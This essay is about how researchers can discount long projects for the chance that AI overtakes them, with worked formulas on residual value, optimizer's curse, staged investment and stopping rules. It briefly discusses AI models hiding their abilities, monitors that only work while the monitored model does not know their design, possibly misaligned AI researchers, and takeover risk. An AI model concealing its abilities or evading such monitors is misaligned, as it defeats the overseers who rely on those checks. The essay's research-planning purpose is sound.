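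OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of its 48 problems and their solutions, so its models may have seen the answers. Epoch AI checked this for GPT-5.4 Pro. The model solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those Epoch had withheld, the opposite of what a leak would predict. For that model at least, the rise in scores seems to reflect ability.

The problems lost most of their use as a test. But a benchmark, unlike a book, starts to have an effect as soon as people run models on it, and later saturation doesn't undo that effect. Suppose its makers had hoped for four years of use, worth about the same each year. Fourteen months would have given them about 30% of the full value, or a residual value of 0.3, before counting anything still useful after saturation, such as the record of how fast the scores rose.

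The question behind the benchmark also survived. On 1 September 2026, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a successor of 68 unsolved problems from the collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom explain that an AI has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%. Epoch needed new problems, but it could presumably reuse much of what it had learned about running such tests.

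Many safety researchers also build tests, and how much a test is still worth once models master it depends on what it measures. If it measures whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a near-perfect score is evidence of the danger the researchers built it to detect. They have the result they needed, even though the test can no longer measure further progress. A test of honesty loses more of its value, because once every model passes, the researcher can't tell whether the models are honest or have learned how to pass. She may have to start again.

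### Leaving work for AI to finish

In these cases people found a use for what was left of their work after AI had overtaken it. Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that researchers can count on a similar use in advance. His main example is agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and act on them. This research can seem pointless if timelines are short, because few people expect it to produce a practical way of making AI safe within a few years.

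Nesov argues that a research programme could be useful even if human researchers leave it hopelessly incomplete. Once AI can do alignment research, somebody will have to decide which research it should do, and the instructions can include directions that people have already partly worked out. If nobody has worked on a direction, the AI will have to rely more on its own judgement about what to pursue, at a time when people may have little reason to trust that judgement. Nesov therefore thinks it can be reasonable to prioritise work that humans alone couldn't make practical for decades. His argument doesn't depend on AI arriving late, because the work is meant to have its effect when AI arrives.

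The history of Erdős's problems gives this some support. Mathematicians stated these problems precisely, collected them and tracked which were still open, and Epoch AI notes that some of the first open problems AI solved came from that collection. The history of language models suggests the opposite. Ellie Pavlick of Brown University told Quanta Magazine about a talk by one of the inventors of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, who stressed how little it owed to any insight about language. The inventors did very well without the decades of unfinished linguistic work available to them.

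Nikola Jurkovic, replying to Nesov, pointed out that someone has to assign AI to the research direction. If an AI company's leaders don't respect that direction, their AI researchers probably won't pursue it, and the earlier work will have been wasted. He concluded that researchers who rely on this plan should put much of their effort into building credibility and a widely accepted account of how the work would help. He also expected a period in which companies hire human experts to supervise large numbers of AI agents, which would favour people with recognised credentials and good relations with those companies.

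John Wentworth, who works on agent foundations, disagreed with Jurkovic about who the decision-makers would be. He argued that no company has a lasting lead, and that as long as one of them keeps selling access to nearly the best models, outside researchers can direct those models themselves. They need the skill to use AI researchers well. Lucas Teixeira objected that the companies control the computing power and would move much more of it to their own research once AI could automate that research. Thane Ruthenis added that companies might stop selling their best models if these became too useful for cyberattacks, or might sell only to large, vetted customers. When progress is fast, being 90 days behind the best model could also be a serious handicap.

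Wentworth's description still fits much of the present. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged the use of AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and company leaders didn't choose the topics. But the argument is about a later period, when AI does most of the research and every company wants the computing power for itself. A theoretical question that an outsider could pursue for a few hundred dollars is fairly safe from this problem, but the success of a direction that needs thousands of AI agents for months should depend heavily on whether anyone with that much computing power takes it seriously.

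In another reply, Charbel-Raphaël agreed that a half-finished paper on decision theory is probably better than nothing for a future AI researcher, but guessed that short timelines reduce the usefulness of long-term research by a factor of ten. If that factor is treated as a residual value, s is 0.1, and a 50% chance of being overtaken lowers a project's expected value by 45%. He didn't explain the factor, and Nesov gave no figure of his own. Nesov's title suggests that s is close to 1, but his argument supports only an s above 0.

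Not all of Charbel-Raphaël's reasons bear on s. He stressed that theory takes time away from policy and from making current models safer. That is a good reason to compare projects, but it doesn't change what the theory would be worth once AI arrived. He also doubted whether agent foundations is heading in the right direction. That does bear on s, because a wrong theory could entrench bad ideas in the AI's research, which would make s negative.

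He also asked whether the argument was motivated reasoning, because it gives people who love long-term theory a reason to keep doing it. Wanting a conclusion doesn't make it false, but most of the people estimating s for agent foundations chose to work on it, and they would be wise to ask a colleague with nothing at stake for an estimate.

### Which work an AI could take up

An AI can most easily continue work when someone can check the result. A proof in Lean either passes or fails, so it doesn't matter much whether anyone trusts the AI that wrote it. Safety research rarely has such a check. A computer could verify a theorem about ideal agents, but not whether the theorem helps make a real model safe. Several people who replied to Nesov worried about this, since his plan relies on AIs to do the research, and those AIs might be misaligned. One of them, writing as Mis-Understandings, concluded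 that the most useful things to prepare are a way to verify an approach and evidence about whether it can work. On that view, a researcher who expects AI to finish her project should do the hardest part first. If it fails, a clear account of why would save her successors, human or AI, from trying it again.

Data that takes years to gather can also keep its value. Another commenter, avturchin, gave the example of research on ageing, where much of the work is following slow changes over decades. Greater intelligence wouldn't shorten the time needed to collect a 20-year record of somebody's health. In AI policy, a study that interviews the same 500 office workers every year while their employers adopt AI would have the same advantage, because nobody in 2031 could go back and ask them how they felt in 2027. Ordinary software would keep little of its value, because a capable AI could rewrite it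 from a description.

Some safety work is hard to hand over to an AI even if the AI is able to do it. A monitor may catch a misbehaving model only because the model doesn't know how the monitor works, and a researcher who asked a similar model to finish the design would reveal that information. Mis-Understandings also mentioned work whose quality is hard to judge, where people would have to rely on the researcher's good faith. David Manheim replied that such questions would still be worth investigating with AI, though people would have to check the work to a higher standard.

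Much also depends on whether the researcher has recorded her work. If she has spent three years developing a sense of which research directions are promising but has written none of it down, an AI can't build on it. DeepMind could use the protein experimenters' structures because they were in a public archive in a standard form, whereas a hard drive of unlabelled files would have been of little use.

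### Estimating s for a particular project

Nobody can calculate s precisely, but a researcher can get a rough figure by asking:

- In what ways could AI overtake the project, and what would be left in each case? If the window for influence closes, the answer is usually close to nothing.
- How much of the work would exist by then, in a form that other people could use?
- Which parts could an AI reproduce within a few weeks? Those count for almost nothing.
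- Who would take up the rest? Would they have enough access to AI to do it, and could they check the results?
- Would somebody who gains nothing from the project give a similar answer?

The researcher developing a test for whether a model is hiding its abilities puts the chance that AI overtakes her project at 50%. She arrives at this by adding a 35% chance that developers move to models on which her test doesn't work and a 15% chance that the time in which the project could be useful runs out, which would leave her with nothing.

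If the project succeeded, she thinks half its value would come from companies using the test, 30% from the method behind it, and 20% from a collection of transcripts in which today's models hide what they can do. The test would be useless on new models. She guesses that the method would keep half its value, since other researchers could adapt it. The transcripts would keep their value because nobody could collect them again once developers had withdrawn the old models, but she might have only three-quarters of them by then. The method and the transcripts would each contribute 15% of the project's full value, so s would be 0.3 if the models change.

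Her haircut is then 35% × 0.7 + 15% × 1, or about 40%. If twice as much of the project would survive a change of models as she thinks, the haircut is 29%, and if nothing would, it is 50%. The gap between Ord's forecast and Kokotajlo's is wider than that range, so she should probably settle which event would overtake her project before she spends long refining her estimate of s.

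## Applying the haircut and comparing projects

The researcher developing a test for hidden abilities has a haircut of about 40%. To decide whether to go ahead, she also has to consider what else she would do with the time. A haircut changes which project she should choose only if it changes how the projects rank. If every option loses the same fraction of its value, the ranking stays the same. For example, a doctoral student choosing between two four-year topics that the same event would spoil can leave AI out of that choice, even if she thinks the event is 90% likely.

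The comparison is easiest when the alternative faces no risk from AI. Advising a government on a bill that it will vote on next month comes close. If the long project is R times as good as the alternative before any discount, and its haircut is h, it stays ahead when:

R > 1 ÷ (1 − h)

A 50% haircut therefore changes the choice only if the long project is less than twice as good as the alternative before the haircut. The researcher's test has a 40% haircut, so it has to be about 1.7 times as good as a safe alternative to be worth choosing.

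### Short projects lose value too

Most alternatives also risk being overtaken by AI. In the example of the researcher with five years to allocate, a 50% risk reduces the long project's value from 100 to 50. The five short projects are worth 8 each, or 40 in total. Multiplying each 8 by the chance that AI has not arrived when that project pays off reduces the total to about 26.9. The short projects therefore keep 67% of their value, while the long one keeps 50%.

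The choice depends on the ratio between these two shares:

Relative haircut = 1 − (share the long project keeps) ÷ (share the alternative keeps)

Here the relative haircut is about 26%, so the long project is the better choice if its undiscounted value is more than about 1.35 times that of the short ones. In the example it is 2.5 times theirs, so the long project is clearly better. A long project that would do only 30% more good than its rival, and has a 50% chance of being overtaken, is clearly worse if the rival is safe from being overtaken. Against five short projects, which could also be overtaken, it has 97% of their value after the haircut, which is close enough to a tie for other considerations to decide.

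The table repeats the calculation for other levels of risk, assuming a constant hazard rate.

| Chance that AI arrives within five years | Long project keeps | Five short projects keep | Relative haircut | Advantage needed over the short projects | Advantage needed over a safe alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 88% | 9% | 1.10 times | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 26% | 1.35 times | 2 times |
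| 80% | 20% | 42% | 53% | 2.11 times | 5 times |
| 90% | 10% | 31% | 68% | 3.08 times | 10 times |

Even with a 90% risk of being overtaken, a long project can be worth choosing if it is more than about three times as good as a series of short ones.

The relative haircut also depends on when the risk falls within the five years. If the whole 50% falls in the first year, before the researcher has finished anything, the short projects also lose half their value and the relative haircut is zero. If it all falls in the fifth year, four of the short projects have already paid off, so the relative haircut is 44% and the long project has to be 1.8 times as good. Someone who expects a breakthrough in four or five years should therefore be more reluctant to start a five-year project than the table suggests.

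Delays after the work is finished can also change which project is better. If companies take a year to adopt the results of either kind of project, the comparison stays the same, because the extra year reduces the value of both by 13%. But if the long project's results take two years to adopt and the short project's are adopted immediately, the long project keeps just 38% of its value and has to be nearly 1.8 times as good as the short one.

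The two options may also have different deadlines. Suppose the short projects are pieces of software that an automated coder would make moot, and the long one is the treaty design, which only transformative AI would make moot. Brendan Halstead's adjusted forecast implies a 68% chance of an automated coder by the end of 2031, if nobody deliberately slows development, while Ord's implies a 23% chance of transformative AI. The software then keeps 53% of its value over five years and the treaty keeps 77%. The treaty would be the better choice even if it were worth only 70% as much as the software before the discount. So allowing for AI can make a slow project look better relative to faster ones.

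### How often the best option stays the best

How hard it is for a project to have an advantage of 1.35 or 2 times depends on how much projects differ. Ord guessed, without calculating it, that if the best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it would remain the best about half the time. The calculation below is this report's own illustration.

Suppose the values of a researcher's options follow a Pareto distribution, in which most options are modest and a few are far better. The chance that an option is worth more than x times the minimum is x^(−a), where a, the tail exponent, determines how unequal the options are. One option in ten is worth more than ten times the minimum when a is 1, but only one in a hundred is when a is 2.

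With this distribution, the chance that the best option is at least r times as good as the second best is r^(−a). This chance doesn't depend on how good the second best is or how many options there are, because the part of a Pareto distribution above any given value has the same shape as the whole.

If the alternatives are safe, a long project with a 50% haircut has to be twice as good as the second-best project. The chance of that is 50% when a is 1 and 25% when a is 2. If the alternatives are short projects that face the same yearly risk, the long project has to be only 1.35 times as good, and the chance rises to 74% when a is 1 and 55% when a is 2.

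Ord's "about half" fits the even-odds case with safe alternatives and an a of 1. His own forecast is less pessimistic, at roughly 23% for five years and 44% for ten. On those figures, a slow option would stay best 56% to 77% of the time when a is 1, and 31% to 59% of the time when a is 2. His guess of about half is slightly below the first range and within the second. He also allowed for work on AI risk being more neglected now than later, which counts against some slow projects.

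The calculation makes three assumptions. First, it assumes the best option is slow and all the others are quick and safe. This is unfavourable to the slow project, because slow alternatives would lose value too. Second, it treats the options as independent draws from one distribution. In practice, a researcher's ideas tend to resemble one another because they use the same skills, so her best idea may not be much better than the others. Third, it assumes she knows what each option is worth.

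The answer also depends heavily on a, and Ord gives no data from which to estimate it. If 20% of the options account for 80% of the value, a is about 1.16, and a slow project would have a 45% chance of being at least twice as good as the second best. That might describe the options of someone who could found an organisation, stand for office or write policy memos. For someone choosing between several similar papers, a could easily be 4. Her best paper would have only a 6% chance of being at least twice as good as her second best, so a 50% haircut would nearly always change her choice if the second best were safe from being overtaken.

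### When early and late AI count differently

So far a finished project has been worth the same amount whenever AI arrives after it. A more general formula drops that assumption:

Expected value = the sum, over every year t, of P(t) × V(t)

P(t) is the chance that AI arrives in year t, and V(t) is what the project is worth if it does. A final term covers the possibility that AI never arrives. The haircut formula is the special case where V(t) has only two values, one for arrival before the payoff date and one for arrival after it. But the value of a project meant to make AI go well may also depend on the state of the world when AI arrives.

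In the five-year example, the short projects would be worth 16 if AI arrived during the third year, because two of them would already have produced results, and 40 if it arrived after the fifth. Their expected value is 26.9, of which 6.9 comes from the chance that AI arrives within the five years and 20 from the chance that it arrives later. The long project's 50 depends entirely on later arrival.

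Now suppose that a finished piece of work does L times as much good if AI arrives within the five years as it would if AI arrived later. The short projects are then worth 20 + 6.9 × L, and the long project is the better choice if its undiscounted advantage, R, satisfies:

R > 1 + 0.345 × L

When L is 1, this gives the familiar 1.35. When L is 3, the long project has to be slightly more than twice as good. In the example it is 2.5 times as good, so the short projects are the better choice only if L is above about 4.3.

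Ryan Greenblatt's objection to Ord amounts to the claim that L is well above 1. Mia Taylor and William MacAskill question this in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. They use "leverage" to mean the impact a strategy would have if AI arrived at a given time, leaving aside how likely that time is. They compare worlds in which AI research and development is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

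They accept the familiar arguments that early AI gives people more leverage because the problem is more neglected and the danger is greater. People who work on AI safety also have unusually close ties to the leading companies now, and they would probably lose some influence if governments took over the projects or China took the lead.

But if AI arrives later, those people will have had longer to build up money, staff and knowledge. Taylor and MacAskill say that the effective altruism community, which many of them come from, has historically grown by 10 to 25% a year. AI progress after automation would probably also be slower, giving institutions more warning and perhaps a period when they could employ many controlled AI researchers.

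Greenblatt's comment leaves out another of the note's arguments, that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future that follows is good. Taylor and MacAskill each estimated how good it would be by multiplying together the chances of avoiding several disasters, such as fewer than 20 people controlling nearly all the world's resources. On a scale where the best achievable future is 1, Taylor's results were 0.21 for AI arriving in 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045. MacAskill's were 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. Taylor's figures are several times higher, but both put the 2035 future highest, at 1.29 times the value of the 2027 future for Taylor and 1.54 times for MacAskill. A very early arrival makes extreme concentration of power more likely, and a very late one gives authoritarian countries more influence.

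These ratios give a rough idea of L. If a researcher could reduce the risk of takeover by the same amount in either world, L would be between 0.65 and 0.78, and a long project would need to be only about 1.25 times as good as the short ones. If she could reduce it by three times as much in the early world, L would be about 2, and the long project would need to be about 1.7 or 1.8 times as good. Leverage alone would rule out a project several times better than the alternative only if she believed the difference was much larger than that.

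Forethought's advice depends on what a person has to offer. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately probably have the most leverage if AI comes early, when skilled people would be scarcer than money. Funders probably have more if it comes around 2035, because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well in a year or two. For work on improving the future if there is no AI takeover, such as preventing coups that use AI, Forethought tentatively favours focusing on worlds where AI comes later still, since humanity is then more likely to avoid a takeover. In his comment on Ord's essay, Greenblatt called a similar point the counterargument he had most sympathy for, though he didn't agree with it.

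The numbers are too uncertain to rely on heavily. Taylor and MacAskill describe several of them as guesses, and they say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put the 2027 future highest. This uncertainty doesn't undermine the argument that L is not obviously large. A researcher who had been multiplying the value of early work by five because short timelines are "higher leverage" would need more than that phrase to justify the multiplier.

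The comparison also depends on how useful today's work will be if AI comes late, which Greenblatt and Ord disagree about. Greenblatt thinks that work aimed at short timelines transfers fairly well to long ones. Ord expects the leading companies, the technology and the government in power to have changed by 2035, and says that taking long timelines seriously means being less excited about approaches tailored to the present. If the five short projects would keep only half their value if AI arrived after the fifth year, their expected value falls from 26.9 to 16.9. A long project that held its value would then be the better choice even if it had looked 15% worse than the short ones. How well work holds its value could therefore matter as much as L does. Greenblatt's view probably holds for a general method for monitoring AI agents, and Ord's for a briefing on one company's current safety policy.

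### Work that has to wait

Ord treats the present neglect of AI safety and governance as an extra multiplier on direct work done now. He also agreed in the 80,000 Hours interview that work aimed at short timelines is more neglected. But the multiplier for working now depends on when a person does the work, and a five-year study of deception that begins tomorrow responds to today's neglect as much as a one-month study does. The multiplier counts against plans that delay direct work, such as a doctorate in an unrelated field or many years spent working up to a senior post.

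Suppose someone could either spend five years doing AI policy work or spend two years retraining and three doing the work better. Without a discount, retraining is worthwhile if it makes each year of work at least 1.67 times as valuable, because three years of work must produce as much value as five. Applying the 50% risk from the five-year example to each year's output raises that figure to 1.94.

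Suppose we ignore AI's arrival, but the field grows by 20% a year and the value of one more person's work falls in proportion to the number of people already in it. Retraining then has to make her 2.04 times as productive, so crowding matters slightly more than the haircut in this case. With both crowding and the haircut, it has to make her 2.46 times as productive.

That might still be achievable for a lawyer who could only comment on the rules now but could draft them herself after retraining. The assumption about growth may also undervalue retraining, because a larger field may make better use of a specialist. When Allan Dafoe was trying to found AI governance, a newcomer had few colleagues whose work they could build on, and Ord reports that the field now has hundreds of practitioners. But a newcomer at that time could affect the direction of the whole field, which is much harder for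 the five-hundredth person.

### Estimates of ten or a hundred times

A project with 10 or 100 times the impact of its rival, as in the 80,000 Hours summary, would pass nearly all of these tests. But the multiple is an estimate, and researchers usually pick out a project because its estimate was the highest.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed why choosing the option with the highest estimate leads to disappointment. Every estimate contains some error, and an overrated option is more likely to come out on top than an underrated one. The winner's estimate therefore tends to be too high, even if the estimates are right on average. The same thing happens when builders bid for a contract, since the lowest bid often comes from the firm that has most underestimated its costs. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*,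 describe the same problem in companies' randomised trials, where the changes a company chooses to launch often have exaggerated measured effects.

Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's simplest example, in which three options are equally good and the errors in their estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. On average, the highest estimate is 0.85 units too high with three options and 1.54 units too high with ten. So a researcher who picked the most exciting of ten projects has more reason to doubt their estimate of it than one who compared two.

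The problem shrinks when the options' true values are far apart, because the best one then doesn't need a lucky error to win. Smith and Winkler originally overstated how much it shrinks, and their 2007 correction gives new figures for three evenly spaced options. If each is one unit better than the next, the chosen option still disappoints by 0.54 units on average, rather than the 0.22 originally published. At a spacing of three units, the average disappointment is only 0.07 units and the chance of picking the best option is 98%. This gives Ord some support, since a project that is better than its rivals by more than anyone could plausibly have misjudged will usually be recognisable as the best.

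Errors that all the options share have less effect on the choice between them. Ben-Haim's notes also include Smith and Winkler's example of several strategies for one research project, whose estimates all depend on the same chance of technical success. If that chance is wrong, all the estimates are off in the same direction, so the error doesn't decide which strategy looks best. Similarly, a researcher who expects AI to progress more slowly than it will overrates all her slow projects. This won't much affect which of them she prefers, but it can still lead her to prefer slow projects to quick ones.

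*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, points out that the option with the highest estimate may still be the best one available, even if that estimate is too optimistic. But when a researcher applies a haircut, the size of the lead also matters. If the long project is really 1.5 times as good as a safe alternative and she thinks it is 3 times as good, she ranks the two correctly before the haircut but will still make the wrong choice after a 50% haircut.

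Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what one would have expected before making it. When both the true values and the errors follow bell curves, the corrected figure is:

Corrected estimate = m + w × (estimate − m)

Here m is the average value of comparable projects. The weight w is the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of their true values, divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the error in the estimate. The noisier the estimate, the closer the formula moves it to the average.

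Say a researcher thinks her long project is worth 400 and the five short ones are worth 40 in total. She has done many short projects like these, so she trusts the 40. Comparable long projects have been worth 80 on average, with a standard deviation of 80, and her estimates of such projects have errors with a standard deviation of 160. The weight on her estimate is 80² ÷ (80² + 160²), or 0.2. The corrected value of the long project is 80 + 0.2 × (400 − 80), or 144.

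So her advantage is about 3.6 times rather than tenfold. After the 50% haircut, the long project is worth 72, still more than the discounted short projects (26.9) or a safe alternative (40).

But the result depends heavily on her judgement of comparable projects. If she had judged them to be worth only 40 on average, with a standard deviation of 40, the corrected value would be about 61. After the haircut it would be about 31, which is only slightly more than the short projects and less than the safe alternative. This would reverse her choice between her project and the safe alternative, even though her beliefs about her own project in particular were the same.

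Claiming a hundredfold advantage may not help her. Suppose she had estimated the project at 4,000, with an error ten times as large as before. The formula would give such an uncertain estimate very little weight. Using the original figures for comparable projects, the corrected value would be about 90, less than the 144 she got from claiming a tenfold advantage.

That result relies on the bell curve, which makes a project worth 4,000 practically impossible when the average is 80. With a Pareto distribution and an a of 1, one option in a hundred is at least 100 times as good as the minimum, so dismissing a claim of that size would be a mistake. Ord's case therefore depends in two ways on projects differing widely in value. If a few projects are vastly better than the rest, the best one is more likely to still be the best after the haircut, and an estimate that puts it far ahead is more believable.

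Ben-Haim asks where the probabilities that the remedy requires would come from. For research projects, the obvious source is the record of past projects. The researcher could list slow projects that people in her field once thought outstanding, including those nobody talks about any more, and check what each achieved. She could also get a second estimate. If a colleague who hadn't heard her figure also put the project at 400, and was about as accurate as she is, averaging the two would halve the variance of the error. The weight would rise from 0.2 to 0.33 and the corrected value from 144 to 187, or nearly five times the value of the short projects. If the colleague said 60, the researcher would learn that her own estimate might be much too high before she gave the project five years.

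## How much to invest, and in what stages

A colleague's second estimate may convince the researcher that her project is the best one available, but she still has to decide how much to invest in it. The chance that AI will overtake the project is usually a reason to invest less, but it can be a reason to invest more if the extra effort would finish the project sooner.

### Diminishing returns

Let x be the amount of effort, B(x) the benefit it produces if the project pays off in time, and c the cost of one more unit of effort. She should choose x to maximise:

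Net expected value = (1 − p) × B(x) − c × x

The best amount of effort, x, is the point at which the next unit would cost as much as it adds in expected benefit. How much the chance of being overtaken, p, lowers x depends on how quickly the benefit of extra effort shrinks.

Suppose a team is labelling transcripts to train a deception detector, and each month of its time would produce one unit of value if spent on something else. With logarithmic returns, every doubling of effort adds the same benefit, so the twentieth month adds half as much as the tenth. If the twentieth month adds one unit, the team should work for 20 months when there is no risk of being overtaken by AI. A 50% risk halves each month's expected benefit, so the tenth month now adds one unit, and the best investment falls from 20 months to 10.

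Surveys often have square-root returns, because doubling a survey's precision takes four times as many interviews. If the benefit is proportional to the precision, a 50% risk cuts the best investment to a quarter, from 20 months to 5. With k as a constant that sets the scale of the benefit, the formulas are:

Logarithmic returns, B(x) = k × ln x: best x = (1 − p) × k ÷ c

Square-root returns, B(x) = k × √x: best x = ((1 − p) × k ÷ 2c)²

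The cut is larger for the survey because its returns diminish more slowly. When late months are nearly as useful as early ones, halving the value of every month means many are no longer worth the team's time. The cut is small if returns diminish very steeply. For example, if each month adds 20% less than the month before, a 50% risk shortens the project by only about three months, and the team should still work for about 17 months.

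If the project would keep some of its value after AI overtook it, the expected percentage loss in value replaces p, provided that the share of value kept is the same at every level of effort. With an expected loss of 40%, the best investment is 60% of the original under logarithmic returns and 36% under square-root returns.

A researcher can't respond to a 50% chance of being overtaken by doing half of a project that is worthless until it is complete. If the project is a book, she can only decide whether to write it, how fast, and when to reconsider.

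### Dividing time between projects

The cost c is what the effort would achieve elsewhere. In the labelling example, the team's time was worth 1 a month elsewhere whatever happened with AI. If the same event threatened everything else the team could do, a 50% risk would halve c as well. The two effects would cancel out, and the team should still label transcripts for 20 months. Likewise, someone with a fixed amount of time, whose projects all carry the same risk, should divide her time as she would without AI.

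A researcher with two equally good projects should give less time to the one more likely to be overtaken. If both have logarithmic returns and the same risk, each should get half her time. If one has a 50% risk and the other has none, the risky project's share should fall from 1/2 to 1/3, or from 18 hours of a 36-hour week to 12. With square-root returns, it should fall to 1/5. She keeps working on the risky project in both cases, though in practice some projects need a person's full attention and would fail with only one day a week.

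### Finishing sooner

So far, p has been the same however much the researcher invests. But AI has less time to overtake a project that finishes early.

Suppose a colleague joins the five-year project, which is worth 100 and has a 50% risk of being overtaken, and the two researchers finish it in 2.5 years. With a constant hazard rate, their chance of finishing before AI is the square root of 0.5, or about 71%, so the risk falls to about 29%. The expected value rises from 50 to about 71 for the same five person-years of work. A third equally productive person would add about 9 more, and a fourth about 5.

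The first colleague adds about 9 percentage points to the chance of finishing in time when the five-year risk is 20%, about 21 when it is 50%, and exactly 25 when it is 75%. Above 75% the gain shrinks, because even the faster project will probably be too late. Up to that point, a higher risk strengthens the case for putting more people on the project at once. A researcher who halves her team because of a 50% risk could increase that risk.

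Doubling the effort often doesn't halve the time, however. An experiment may depend on the result of the one before it, and some data take years to appear no matter how many people work on the project. A second researcher on the test for hidden abilities could at best halve the two years of experiments, and wouldn't speed up peer review or adoption by companies. On Kokotajlo's March forecast, finishing a year earlier would reduce the risk from about 50% to about 41%. The researcher could get most of that reduction without hiring anyone, by persuading companies to start adopting the test during peer review.

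New colleagues also need training, and whoever trains them has less time for research. Suppose two people on the five-year project work only 1.4 times as fast as one. They would finish in about 3.6 years, and the expected value would rise by 11, to 61. But the project would take about two more person-years than it would with one person. If each extra person-year could produce 8 in a safe alternative, the second person should work on that instead.

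She could also finish sooner by doing less. A 2.5-year version of the project has the same expected value as the full one if it is 71% as good, and it leaves her 2.5 years for something else.

### The cost of a project that ends early

The formula for net expected value subtracts the full investment even if AI overtakes the project halfway through. That is right for equipment bought at the start, but a researcher can usually stop working once the project is moot. In the five-year example, she has a 50% chance of working the full five years and otherwise stops after 2.2 years on average. Her expected time on the project is therefore 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 2.2, or about 3.6 years.

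The other 1.4 years count in the project's favour only if she has a good use for them. If she could spend them on a safe alternative worth 8 a year, they would add about 11, and the whole plan would be worth 61 instead of 50. Before discounting for the risk of being overtaken, the project would then need to be only about 1.44 times as good as the safe alternative, rather than twice as good. This might apply to a programmer who could move into policy work after an automated coder replaced her software. The treaty designer may gain nothing from stopping early, because the event that ends her project could make the rest of her policy work pointless too.

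She saves the time only if she also notices that the project is moot. An automated coder would probably make the news, but Mowshowitz's point of no return might pass well before anyone recognised it.

Some costs can't be recovered even if the researcher notices at once that AI has overtaken her project. A lab that signs a five-year contract for computing power has to pay for all five years. If it rents by the month and stops when the project is overtaken, it pays for 3.6 years on average, so renting is cheaper unless its monthly price is more than about 39% above the contract's. The same reasoning can favour short staff contracts, though good people may not accept them.

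### What a first stage can reveal

The researcher may also learn something during the project that would change her mind. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), the economists Dixit and Pindyck stress that most investments are hard to reverse and that firms make them without knowing how conditions will change. A firm that keeps its choice open can act later on better, though still incomplete, information.

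The idea of a real option comes from finance, where an option gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy something at a set price. A real option is the same kind of freedom applied to a project. Firms often use it by delaying, but a researcher can also start with a small first stage, which leaves her free to continue or stop.

Suppose she thinks the chance that AI overtakes her project is either 20% or 80%, and that these are equally likely. Her overall risk is 50%. A one-year first stage would show her which is right. If she commits to all five years regardless, the expected value is:

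0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 20 = 50

If the risk turns out to be 80%, she could instead spend the remaining four years on the safe alternative, which at 8 a year is worth 32. The plan is then worth:

0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 32 = 56

The freedom to switch adds 6, even though her initial estimate of the risk is the same. It can also make a project worth starting when committing to it would not be. If the safe alternative produced 12 a year, it would be worth 60 over five years, more than committing to the project. But starting the project and switching in the bad case would be worth 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 48, or 64.

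In this simplified example, AI never arrives during the first year, the alternative is safe from AI, and if she switches, she loses the value of that year's work but nothing else. If the alternative were instead a series of short projects facing the same 80% risk over the remaining four years, they would be worth only about 13, less than the 20 she could expect from staying. Learning that the risk was high would then give her no reason to switch.

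The least realistic assumption is that a year would settle whether the risk is 20% or 80%. If the first stage identified the right risk 90% of the time, the plan would be worth 53. At 80% accuracy it would be worth 50, no better than committing from the start, because even after a sign of high risk the project would be worth 32, the same as the alternative. AI forecasts have been less reliable than that, as the swings in Lifland's median show.

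A year of work can reveal much more about the project itself. Suppose the risk is known to be 50%, but the project is equally likely to be worth 160 or 40 if it pays off in time. Its expected value is again 80 in the good case and 20 in the bad one, so the staged plan is again worth 56. A pilot experiment might nearly settle which case she is in. The researcher should therefore design her first year mainly to find out whether the method works and whether anybody would use it.

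### Early outputs and review dates

Completing part of the project early reduces the risk even if she learns nothing from it. Suppose the five-year project could deliver a part worth 30 after two years and the remaining 70 at the end. With a constant hazard rate, its expected value would rise from 50 to about 58. If preparing the early release delayed the rest by six months, the expected value would still be about 55. The researcher working on hidden abilities could publish her first transcripts in a standard format after a year and let a company try a rough version of the test.

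An early output is worth producing only if somebody can use it. A progress report for the funder is no more useful if it arrives before AI overtakes the project, and writing several could delay more important work.

She should set review dates in advance, perhaps once a year and before any commitment that would be hard to reverse, such as hiring staff. At each review, she compares what the project can still achieve with what she could do in the remaining time. If she leaves to work on the safe alternative at 8 a year, the five-year project has these stopping points:

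| Years completed | Value of the alternative over the remaining time | Stop if the remaining risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 60% |
| 1 | 32 | 68% |
| 2 | 24 | 76% |
| 3 | 16 | 84% |
| 4 | 8 | 92% |

The table assumes she chooses once, at the review, and sticks to her choice. If she could leave later, she would be slightly more willing to continue.

She usually won't be near these limits. If AI has not arrived and her view of the yearly risk is unchanged, the risk of being overtaken before she finishes falls from 50% to 43% after one year and 13% after four. A project that was worth starting at 50% therefore looks better each year, and she would need a substantial change in the evidence to justify stopping.

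She should also write down what evidence would count, because it is easier to be strict about a project before spending three years on it. For the test for hidden abilities, the conditions might be:

- Stop after nine months if the method can't detect hidden abilities in a model that another team has trained to conceal them.
- Stop if two leading developers release models that defeat the test and a month of work doesn't repair it. Publish the transcripts and the method first.
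- Stop if an AI system can build an equally good test in a week.
- Sign no contract longer than a year until at least one company has agreed to try the test.

"Stop if AI progress is fast" would be a poor condition, because people could disagree about whether progress had been fast, and the researcher could always find a reason to continue.

### Sunk costs

The limits in the table rise because less work remains, so she gives up less by continuing. Counting the years already spent as a reason to continue is the sunk-cost fallacy. Suppose that after four years she learns that the final year carries a 95% risk. Finishing is worth 5 in expectation and the alternative is worth 8, so she should leave, despite the four years she has spent.

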